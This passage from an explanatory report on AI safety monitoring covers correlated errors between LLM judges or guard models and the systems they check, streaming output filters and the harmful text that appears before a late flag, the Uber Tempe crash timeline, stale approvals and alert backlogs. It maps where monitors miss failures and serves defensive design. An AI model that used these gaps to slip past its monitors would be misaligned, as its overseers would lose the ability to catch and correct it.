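*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where it would give 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

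This affects any system in which one model grades another. If a chatbot gets 100 questions wrong and the judge would get 50 of them wrong too, the judge will approve the wrong answers that match its own. At the 60% rate, it will approve 30, compared with about 17 if its errors are random. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

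Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Its basic form is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate should agree on 82% of questions (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The researchers refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each option.

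They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

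Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Two 2026 papers tested whether a panel of judges can solve the problem. Both estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

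effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

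The correct answer in that test was the majority view of 100 people. They often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli estimated that shared difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer grouping of items.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well newer models pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the RewardBench collection. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

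The covariance formula shows what such a correlation means. For two particular judges, the covariance is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of their errors. If each judge errs on 8% of items, the probability that both err is

0.08 × 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

The two judges are both wrong on 4.8% of items, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

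None of these experiments measured how often a guard model passes a particular chatbot's harmful answers. Checking an answer may also be easier than producing one, which could reduce the overlap in their mistakes. Still, the evidence is against assuming that a guard model's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's just because another developer built it.

### What the two components may share

Developers often make a guard model by fine-tuning an existing language model, and the chatbot it monitors may be built on the same one. Kim and colleagues tested two Llama models, one of them an image-reading version based on the other's family, and found that they gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Company names do not always reveal such a link. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their shared errors, and the researchers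 knew of no public connection between them. On the larger of the two leaderboards they studied, a shared architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and a shared company raised it by 6.6.

Many language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which is a plausible reason why models from different companies make the same errors, but nobody has isolated its effect. Hossain and colleagues tested another explanation, that training models on preferences makes their errors more alike. When they gave three small models this training, the average correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Shared written instructions can also lead a system and its monitor to make the same error. If a company trains its chatbot and its guard model using one safety policy that doesn't mention mixing cleaning products, both may treat the subject as harmless.

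A shared sensor sets a minimum rate of joint failure. If glare blinds a car's camera on 0.5% of trips and the driving system then fails, a monitor that relies on the same camera will miss those failures. Better monitor software can reduce the other joint failures, but not these.

A fault in shared infrastructure is dangerous when it disables the monitor but leaves the software agent running, or when it gives both the same false information. If they read the same outdated copy of a customer database, for example, the monitor may confirm that a record is safe to delete when it isn't. An outage that stops both may do no harm, because the agent can't act while the monitor is down. Adding copies of a component doesn't protect against a fault that affects every copy. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant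 system.

### Making the monitor different

A monitor that is less accurate on average can protect better if its misses overlap less with the primary system's failures. In the worked example, the monitor missed 10% of failures spread evenly across inputs but 45% of the primary system's own. If a developer replaced it with one that missed 20% of failures on every kind of input, the average miss rate would double, but failures would get past the monitor on only 0.2% of inputs instead of 0.45%. A replacement that missed half of all failures would let them through on 0.5% of inputs, which is worse than the original. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a component can be very different from its partner but so unreliable that the pair becomes worse.

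The developer could also keep the old monitor and add the new one. If either alarm is enough to trigger an intervention, and the two monitors miss failures independently on each kind of input, only 0.09% get through. But false alarms would increase. If each monitor raises a false alarm in 2% of harmless cases, the pair may raise one in nearly 4%. Requiring both alarms would reduce false alarms, but the pair would then miss 56% of the primary system's failures, more than the old monitor missed alone.

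#### Different sensors

A monitor with its own LiDAR can still detect an obstacle when glare blinds the driving system's camera. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiment had its own sensors but still missed many crashes. Different sensors protect mainly against physical failures. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the programs processing the readings can still share design errors. For instance, both might be designed on the assumption that a parked car will stay parked. A different sensor may also be unable to check everything. LiDAR can measure the distance to a traffic light but can't detect whether it is red.

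#### Different model families

Choosing a model from another company seems to help less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) also reports strongly correlated errors among 15 small models that estimated quantities, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

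Mixing strong and weak models did make their errors more independent. The average error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The table shows how this affected majority votes on RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
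| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel's judges were the most independent, but the panel was less accurate than the three leading models because its small models made many errors of their own. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three leading models. A developer therefore has to test the combination on the intended task. More elaborate ways of counting votes are unlikely to make a poor panel much more accurate. Even with access to the correct answers, the methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

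A different type of learned judge may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which do the same grading faster and more cheaply. The two types tended to make the same errors, and using them in sequence brought only small gains.

Language models have also made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. But the method has drawbacks besides the expense of writing the code. Airbus used different software versions in its A320, while Boeing decided against them for its 777 because it expected that keeping the versions separate would restrict communication between software and system engineers, who catch errors in the requirements by talking to each other.

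#### Simple rules beside learned checks

A fixed rule can avoid many of the errors that two learned models share. Suppose a software agent pays refunds and a language model checks each one for fraud. The same convincing but false story may lead the agent to grant a refund and the model to approve it. A rule that a person must approve any refund above $500 would still apply, because it depends only on the amount.

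Some older evidence suggests that a simple check can work well. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment with professional programmers in which a test checked the main program's output, and the system switched to a second program if the output failed. The second program didn't need all the functions of the first. This setup averted about 70% of the main program's failures. The experiment involved no machine learning, so the figure may not carry over to a rule used alongside a language model.

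Rules make errors of their own. If 3% of honest refunds exceed $500, the rule sends them all to a person. It also misses fraud below the limit. Lowering the limit to $100 would catch more fraud but might delay a third of honest customers. The rule also depends on accurate input. If a currency error changes a $4,000 refund to $40 before it reaches the agent, the fraud check and the rule, all three will let it through.

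## Checking text while it is being generated

A monitor whose errors differ from the primary system's can still fail if it has to decide too early. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chatbots stream the answer, showing each piece as the model produces it so that the customer can start reading at once. A filter on a streamed answer therefore has to judge unfinished text. The company also has to choose whether to hold each piece back until the filter has checked it, or show it immediately and withdraw it later if necessary.

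In the bleach example, the filter read each 30-word piece separately. If the company instead lets it read everything the model has written so far, the filter can catch the bleach and the descaler together. But it then has to decide many times per answer, usually with less text than it had in its tests.

### How much text gets out before an alarm

Suppose the model writes 60 tokens a second, and the filter runs after every 50 tokens and takes 0.5 seconds. The app shows the text immediately. If a dangerous passage starts with the first token of a block, the model writes all 50 tokens before the check begins and another 30 while it runs:

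50 + 60 × 0.5 = 80 tokens

That is about 60 words, more than enough for the bleach advice. The customer receives only that much if the filter recognizes the danger at the first check. If the filter needs one more block, the customer receives 130 tokens.

Checking more often helps only up to a point. With a check every 10 tokens, the total falls to 40 tokens, but 30 of those are still generated while the check runs. The filter would also have to start a new check every 0.17 seconds, so three would be running at once.

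The app can avoid this exposure by buffering, which means releasing each block only after it passes the filter. The customer then waits about 1.3 seconds for the first words (0.83 seconds to write the block and 0.5 to check it). After that, the text appears as fast as the model writes it, because the filter checks one block while the model writes the next. But if a dangerous passage spans several blocks and the filter doesn't recognize it until the third, the first two are already on the screen.

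Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a filter that buffers text in short, sentence-like chunks. Their average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. They calculated the extra delay for three designs:

- A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds.
- Pausing the model for a check after every chunk added 576 milliseconds.
- Checking each chunk while the model wrote the next one added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second.

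At 320 tokens a second, the model finished chunks faster than the filter could check them, and the delay in the overlapping design rose to about 0.1 seconds. These figures use the average time per check, so the delay could be longer on a server with a queue of requests.

The table compares the possible schedules for an answer of that length at 60 tokens a second.

| | Every token | Every sentence chunk | Complete answer |
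|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 160 | 16 | 1 |
| Text available to the filter | Often stops in the middle of a phrase | Mostly whole phrases | Everything |
| Wait for the first text, with buffering | 0.02 s plus one check | 0.17 s plus one check | 2.7 s plus one check |
| Harmful text shown before the check starts, without buffering | 1 token | Up to 10 tokens | Up to 160 tokens |

Frequent checks also require more computation. A filter that rereads everything written so far after each of the 16 chunks reads 1,360 tokens in total, 8.5 times the length of the answer, unless it stores its earlier calculations.

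### What cloud providers offer

Microsoft buffers streamed text by default and releases it in chunks after they pass the filter. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which checks the text while the app receives every token immediately. Microsoft warns that with this option some harmful content "could be displayed to the user", but it guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, three times as many as in the example above.

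In October 2024, the asynchronous filter was in preview, available to customers whom Microsoft had approved to modify their filters. By April 2026, Microsoft's *Content streaming* listed it as generally available to all customers. The guide recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous filter for uses such as creative writing assistants. With the asynchronous filter, harmful text can appear briefly before the flag arrives. Microsoft calls this expected behavior and leaves the developer's app to remove the text.

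One of Microsoft's sample responses shows how late the flag can be. A user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the service starts sending them. A background message rates the text safe in the categories of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Another message then reports copyrighted material and ends the stream. The flag covers nearly 1,000 characters, all of which the app has already received.

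Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the same choice. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), asynchronous chunks "may contain inappropriate content until guardrails scan completes". Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information such as a phone number or address, presumably because the customer would already have received it. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default checking interval of 50 characters, about eight English words, which developers can lengthen to make fewer calls to the filter.

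Other companies sell software that connects apps to these filters. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes one such product, which can collect, for example, 50 tokens of an answer before sending them to AWS for a check. By default it checks only the user's input, so a developer who sets how many tokens to collect but doesn't turn on output checking has no filter on the answers.

An asynchronous filter may protect someone who runs into a dangerous passage by accident, even though it removes the text late. At 60 tokens a second, text appears about ten times faster than most people read, so a customer may have read only a few words of the passage when the app deletes it. The filter offers much less protection when the user wanted the passage and is saving the stream, or when the reader is a software agent that acts on the text at once.

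### Why repeated checks raise more false alarms

A harmless answer reaches the customer in full only if it passes every check. Evaluations of streaming filters therefore tend to be strict. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for instance, counts an answer as flagged if the filter triggers at any time.

Suppose a filter raises a false alarm on 1% of its checks, and a harmless answer of 2,000 tokens goes through a check every 50 tokens. That makes 40 checks. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

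1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

so the filter would stop a third of long harmless answers.

The errors are not independent. Late in an answer, each check rereads almost the same text as the one before, so a filter that has just passed 1,000 tokens will probably pass 1,050. False alarms also tend to cluster on certain subjects. Suppose they all occur in the 5% of harmless answers that discuss medicines, where each check errs 20% of the time. The average is still 1% per check. Over 40 checks, the filter stops nearly all of the answers about medicines and none of the others. That is about 5% of all harmless answers, compared with 33% if the errors were independent.

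This makes repeated checking look less harmful, but the 1% may be wrong. If the company measured it on complete answers, the rate on unfinished ones may be much higher. For example, a chatbot might write that some people take a double dose to make up for a missed pill, and explain in the next sentence why they shouldn't. A filter that checks only the first sentence can't take the warning into account.

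Yu and colleagues measured this effect with StreamSafe, a collection of answers they built. One of the filters they tested, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, is designed for complete answers and did very well on them, with an F1 of 95.3. But when they ran it again after each new chunk, it flagged 45.39% of the safe answers at least once.

The test set had 683 safe answers and about 520 unsafe ones. With an F1 of 95.3 on complete answers, the guard model wrongly flagged at most about 51 of the safe ones, or 7.5%. In the streaming test, it flagged 310 safe answers, so it stopped at least 250 partway that it would have passed if it had checked the complete answer.

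StreamSafe may be an unusually hard case because its answers include the model's reasoning, which may discuss a harmful request at length before the model refuses it. On four collections that other researchers built, the same guard model flagged between 5% and 20% of safe answers. The rate of false alarms also depends on the filter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, had a similar F1 on complete StreamSafe answers (95.8) but flagged only 7.35% of the safe ones during streaming. On the Safe-RLHF collection, it flagged 29%.

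An earlier experiment also found a large increase. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained classifiers on complete answers and ran them on the same kind of answers token by token. They also trained a filter, the Streaming Content Monitor, to judge unfinished text. The table gives the share of harmless answers each version stopped.

| Underlying model | Trained on complete answers, tested on complete answers | Trained on complete answers, tested during streaming | Streaming Content Monitor |
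|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The largest classifier also caught more harmful answers during streaming than on complete text (98.4% compared with 92.3%), so it had simply become much more likely to flag text. Li and colleagues also used data they had collected and labeled themselves. Still, two research groups with different data found the same problem, and a company can easily check for it by running its own filter on partial answers before launch.

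### Filters trained on unfinished text

The Streaming Content Monitor avoided most of these false alarms because its training included a label for every token. Li and colleagues produced the labels by having a language model mark the harmful sentences, then labeling the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. In use, the monitor scores each new token and stops the answer once it has flagged k tokens, a limit the developer chooses. As the researchers raised k, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so a long harmless answer is more likely to reach the limit than a short one.

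At the best settings, the monitor's F1, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, was above 95%, and it stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Harmful answers in this collection averaged about 416 words, so a user of an app without buffering would have received roughly 75 words before the stop. Some stops came before the worst part. In one example, an answer explained that poaching is illegal, and the monitor reacted to the next word, "However", which introduced instructions for people who wanted to poach anyway.

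Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version, which first rates the user's prompt and then labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). *Kelp* (2025) presents a filter that needs labels only for whole answers, which take less work to produce. It scored a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most of the public collections tested. But Kelp reads the chatbot's internal activations, so, like the probes in Duan's tests, it may stop working well when the developer updates the chatbot.

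Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on about 62,000 complete and partial conversations. If an answer became harmful partway through, they labeled the text before that point as safe and the text from there on as unsafe. The next table gives the results on StreamSafe.

| Filter | Unsafe answers caught within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 4 | Within 6 | Safe answers flagged at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
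| SentGuard | 54.6% | 89.8% | 96.3% | 99.8% | about 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 35.2% | 52.0% | 88.4% | 95.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 25.7% | 36.9% | 76.2% | 90.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 31.1% | 67.1% | 88.8% | 7.4% |

Across all five collections, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones. The software also splits text at commas, so these "sentences" are short, and two of them together contain about 20 tokens.

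The researchers also counted sentences from the start of the answer rather than from the first harmful sentence. If an answer turns harmful in its fifth sentence and a filter flags it in the second, the measure counts this as a fast detection, although there was nothing harmful to detect yet. The early flag may be a good forecast or a lucky false alarm, and the measure can't distinguish them.

SentGuard also had an advantage on StreamSafe because it was trained on other conversations from the same collection. The results on other researchers' data are therefore more convincing. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 88.7% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 71.5% for the next best filters, and flagged 4.5% of safe ones. On Safe-RLHF, it was again the fastest but flagged 15.2% of safe answers, more than LlamaGuard 4's 12.3%.

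Training on partial answers seems to explain much of this speed. When Yu and colleagues trained the filter only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of unsafe WildGuardTest answers within two sentences. But they compared the two versions only on detection, so the version trained on partial answers may do better partly because it flags answers more readily.

#### Forecasting the rest of the answer

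A filter could also try to predict where an answer is going. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built a filter called StreamGuard on this idea. They trained it as follows:

1. They took the beginning of an answer and had four language models continue it, four times each.
2. A guard model scored each of the 16 completed answers for harm, from 0 to 1.
3. They averaged the scores and trained StreamGuard to predict that average from the beginning alone.

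If 12 of the 16 continuations scored 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.75, even if the beginning contained nothing harmful yet. An ordinary beginning such as "The" gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless.

The researchers compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard's streaming version on 813 unsafe answers. They counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the sentence marked as unsafe.

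| | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard (8B) | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B, strict) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard missed about 24 fewer answers without raising more false alarms, a modest improvement. Its F1 was 97.5, compared with 95.9, but every answer in that test was unsafe, so the score doesn't reflect false alarms. The false-alarm rates in the table come from a separate set of harmless answers that share many words with unsafe requests. In 91% of the unsafe answers, the marked sentence was the first one, so the test provides little evidence about answers that turn dangerous later, as the bleach advice did.

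Both filters stopped an answer only after two alarms in a row. With independent errors, this rule would cut the 33% in the earlier example to about 0.4%, but real errors often repeat, so the benefit is smaller. The rule also delays every correct alarm by one check, which is one token if the filter checks every token and 50 tokens if it checks every 50. Checking every token is practical, because the filters in this study took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and a model that writes 60 tokens a second takes about 17 milliseconds per token.

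Forecasting still involves a trade-off between catching unsafe answers early and avoiding false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it flagged 95.1% of unsafe answers on time, but the false alarm rate rose to 6.8%. When they used the least harmful continuation, it flagged 82.5% on time, with a false alarm rate of 4.1%.

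A filter's forecasts also depend on which model wrote the continuations it learned from. StreamGuard was on time for 93.8% of unsafe answers when only Llama 3 8B wrote them, and for 85.9% when only Qwen2.5 7B did. A company's own chatbot may behave differently from both. If it often starts on a risky subject and then refuses, a filter that learned from less cautious models may stop answers that would have ended safely.

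## Alarms and interventions that come too late

When a text filter reacts late, the customer sees some extra words, which the app may still be able to delete. But a car or a robot can't undo a movement. For systems that act on the physical world, the hazard determines how early an alarm must come, and even a correct alarm can't prevent the harm if it comes too late.

### The time budget

A monitor has to pick up signs of a hazard and decide that they are serious, and then its intervention needs time to work. All of this has to fit into the time before the hazard becomes harm:

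sensing time + deciding time + intervening time < time from the start of the hazard to harm

The first two terms make up the detection delay. For a moving vehicle, it helps to convert time into distance. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 meters each second, so one second of delay costs about 14 meters. The stopping condition for a safety filter, v² ≤ 2ad, left this out. With a total delay of t seconds before the brakes take hold, it becomes

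v × t + v² / 2a ≤ d

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, can brake at 8 meters per second squared, and has an obstacle 30 meters ahead. Braking takes 12 meters, which leaves 18 meters, or 1.3 seconds, for all delays combined. If the sensors take 0.1 seconds, the software 0.3 and the brakes 0.2, the car stops with almost 10 meters to spare. If the engineers then add a one-second wait so that the software can confirm the obstacle is real, the delay rises to 1.6 seconds. The car hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h, even though the sensors, software and brakes all work correctly.

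Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that the time available for a useful response depends on the physical process. A robot told to wash a cup can plan slowly where to take it, but it has to correct its grip quickly if the cup starts to slip. A monitor that runs once every two seconds might be fast enough to check the plan but too slow to help when the cup slips.

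### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually useful because it times the events to fractions of a second.

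The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lights, and the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk. The car approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h), or 20 meters per second.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
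| 5.2 | Unknown object (by LiDAR) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
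| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The wait ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the system took another 4.4 seconds to predict that she would cross the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

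#### The one-second wait

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when this one-second period began.

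Uber told the NTSB that it had added the wait because a false alarm might cause the car to make an unnecessary extreme maneuver. This was a reasonable worry. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those, if any, followed needless braking.

The wait applied only in emergencies, when there was least time to spare. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that already required harder braking than the system was allowed to use, and after another second at nearly full speed, it would require even harder braking. The system could therefore avoid a crash by braking after the wait only if the other road user had moved or the first estimate had been wrong. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just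 to make a crash less severe.

Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft, also delays intervening to avoid needless interventions, but only while the aircraft can still recover. Uber's system waited one second regardless of how much time was left before a collision.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from the woman and traveling at 43 mph when the wait began. The Tempe police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 meters. Immediate full braking might have narrowly prevented the crash or reduced it to a very slow one.

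But the driving system would not have used full braking. At its limit of 5 meters per second cubed, it needed 1.4 seconds just to build up to the 7 meters per second squared it allowed itself. If it had started braking at once within those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Removing the wait alone would have changed little. Recognizing the danger one second earlier, about 2.2 seconds before impact, would have let the car stop within the same limits. (These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.)

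#### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system took over from the human driver. According to Volvo and Uber, this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands.

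After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes come on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car also gave her time to walk clear.

These results may be too favorable. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also traveling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed given for the pedestrian function. And a drop from 43 mph to below 10 exceeds 28 mph, the most the NTSB says the system could slow the car to protect a pedestrian. Still, the car had an inactive system that might have prevented the crash, and the NTSB concluded that switching it off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

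#### The operator as the last resort

Uber's design relied mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. She looked up about one second before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

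An alert would have helped the driver only if it had come much earlier. She needed about a second to go from looking up to turning the wheel, so an alert at the start of the wait would probably have left her almost no time to brake. Volvo's warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, might have left her about a second and a half to brake.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The operator broke the company's rule against using a phone, but the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had made this worse a few months before the crash by cutting the crew from two people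 to one.

#### What Uber changed

Uber shortened the wait in steps and then removed it. The new software brakes hard even when that can only make a crash less severe, and can build up braking four times as fast. It keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and it allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so that Volvo's protections could stay on. When Uber simulated the crash with new software, the car recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it.

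Uber reported that removing the wait had not increased false alarms. But by then the company was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. A car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared stops in 9 meters from 25 mph, compared with 29 meters from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the software therefore has more time to assess a possible hazard before it needs to brake hard, so Uber's result may not hold at higher speeds.

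### Checks that go out of date

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's system planned to steer right, around the woman, but it calculated the path as if she were a stationary object. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

Any action that a monitor approves can also become unsafe if the situation changes before the system carries it out. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Making the monitor more accurate doesn't help, because the approval was correct when the monitor gave it.

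Robots are especially vulnerable to delay. Gao and colleagues explain that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a suitable target can be out of date before the robot moves. To save time, some robots carry out one sequence of actions while they compute the next. Their designers then have to decide when a new observation is reason to replace the old sequence.

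The fault is also hard to diagnose afterward. In an example from the survey, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an old estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp, or moved too late. An engineer who sees only the failed grasp can't tell which of these happened, so the records have to show what the robot observed and when.

Software agents can have the same problem over a period of hours. Suppose an agent asks to delete a company's old backup files. An engineer sees that a newer backup exists and approves the request at 2 p.m. At 3 p.m. a disk fault destroys the newer backup. At 4 p.m. the agent reaches that step in its task and deletes the old files, which are now the only copy.

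One remedy is to repeat the check when the agent acts. Just before the deletion, the software would confirm that a newer backup exists and can be read. Confirming only that the engineer had approved the request would be little use, because the check needs to cover the fact that made the action safe. It should also run as close to the action as possible, ideally with the newer backup locked until the deletion is complete. A robot can't lock its surroundings, so its check has to allow for whatever might move while it acts.

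The other remedy is to make approvals expire. The faster the situation can become unsafe, the sooner they should expire. Suppose a monitor lets a robot arm swing because nobody is within 2 meters of its reach. A person walking at 1.5 meters per second could cover that distance in 1.3 seconds. If the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, the approval should expire after 0.9 seconds unless the monitor renews it.

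For the backup files, a probability is more useful than a strict limit. If something that would change the engineer's decision happens once every 50 hours on average, an approval that the agent uses after 4 hours is out of date about 8% of the time. If the agent uses it within 10 minutes, the figure is about 0.3%.

Short expiry times on approvals make more work for human reviewers, because a slow agent has to ask again when its approval expires. If requests wait a long time for review, some will be out of date before anyone reads them.

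### How alerts pile up

When a monitor alerts people, the time budget has to include how long each alert waits for someone to look at it. That wait depends mostly on how many false alarms arrive with the alert.

Suppose a company's agents handle a million cases a week and one case in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Cases | Alerts |
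|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes about 840 hours, which is a 40-hour week for 21 people.

If the company hires 20 reviewers, one fewer than the 21 it needs, they can do 800 hours of review a week, and the backlog grows by about 40 hours a week. After ten weeks the backlog is about 400 hours, so a new alert waits about half a week if the reviewers take alerts in order.

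Alerts also wait when there are enough reviewers, because they arrive irregularly. A standard result from queueing theory describes one reviewer who handles alerts in order, when alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average:

average wait = average review time × load / (1 − load)

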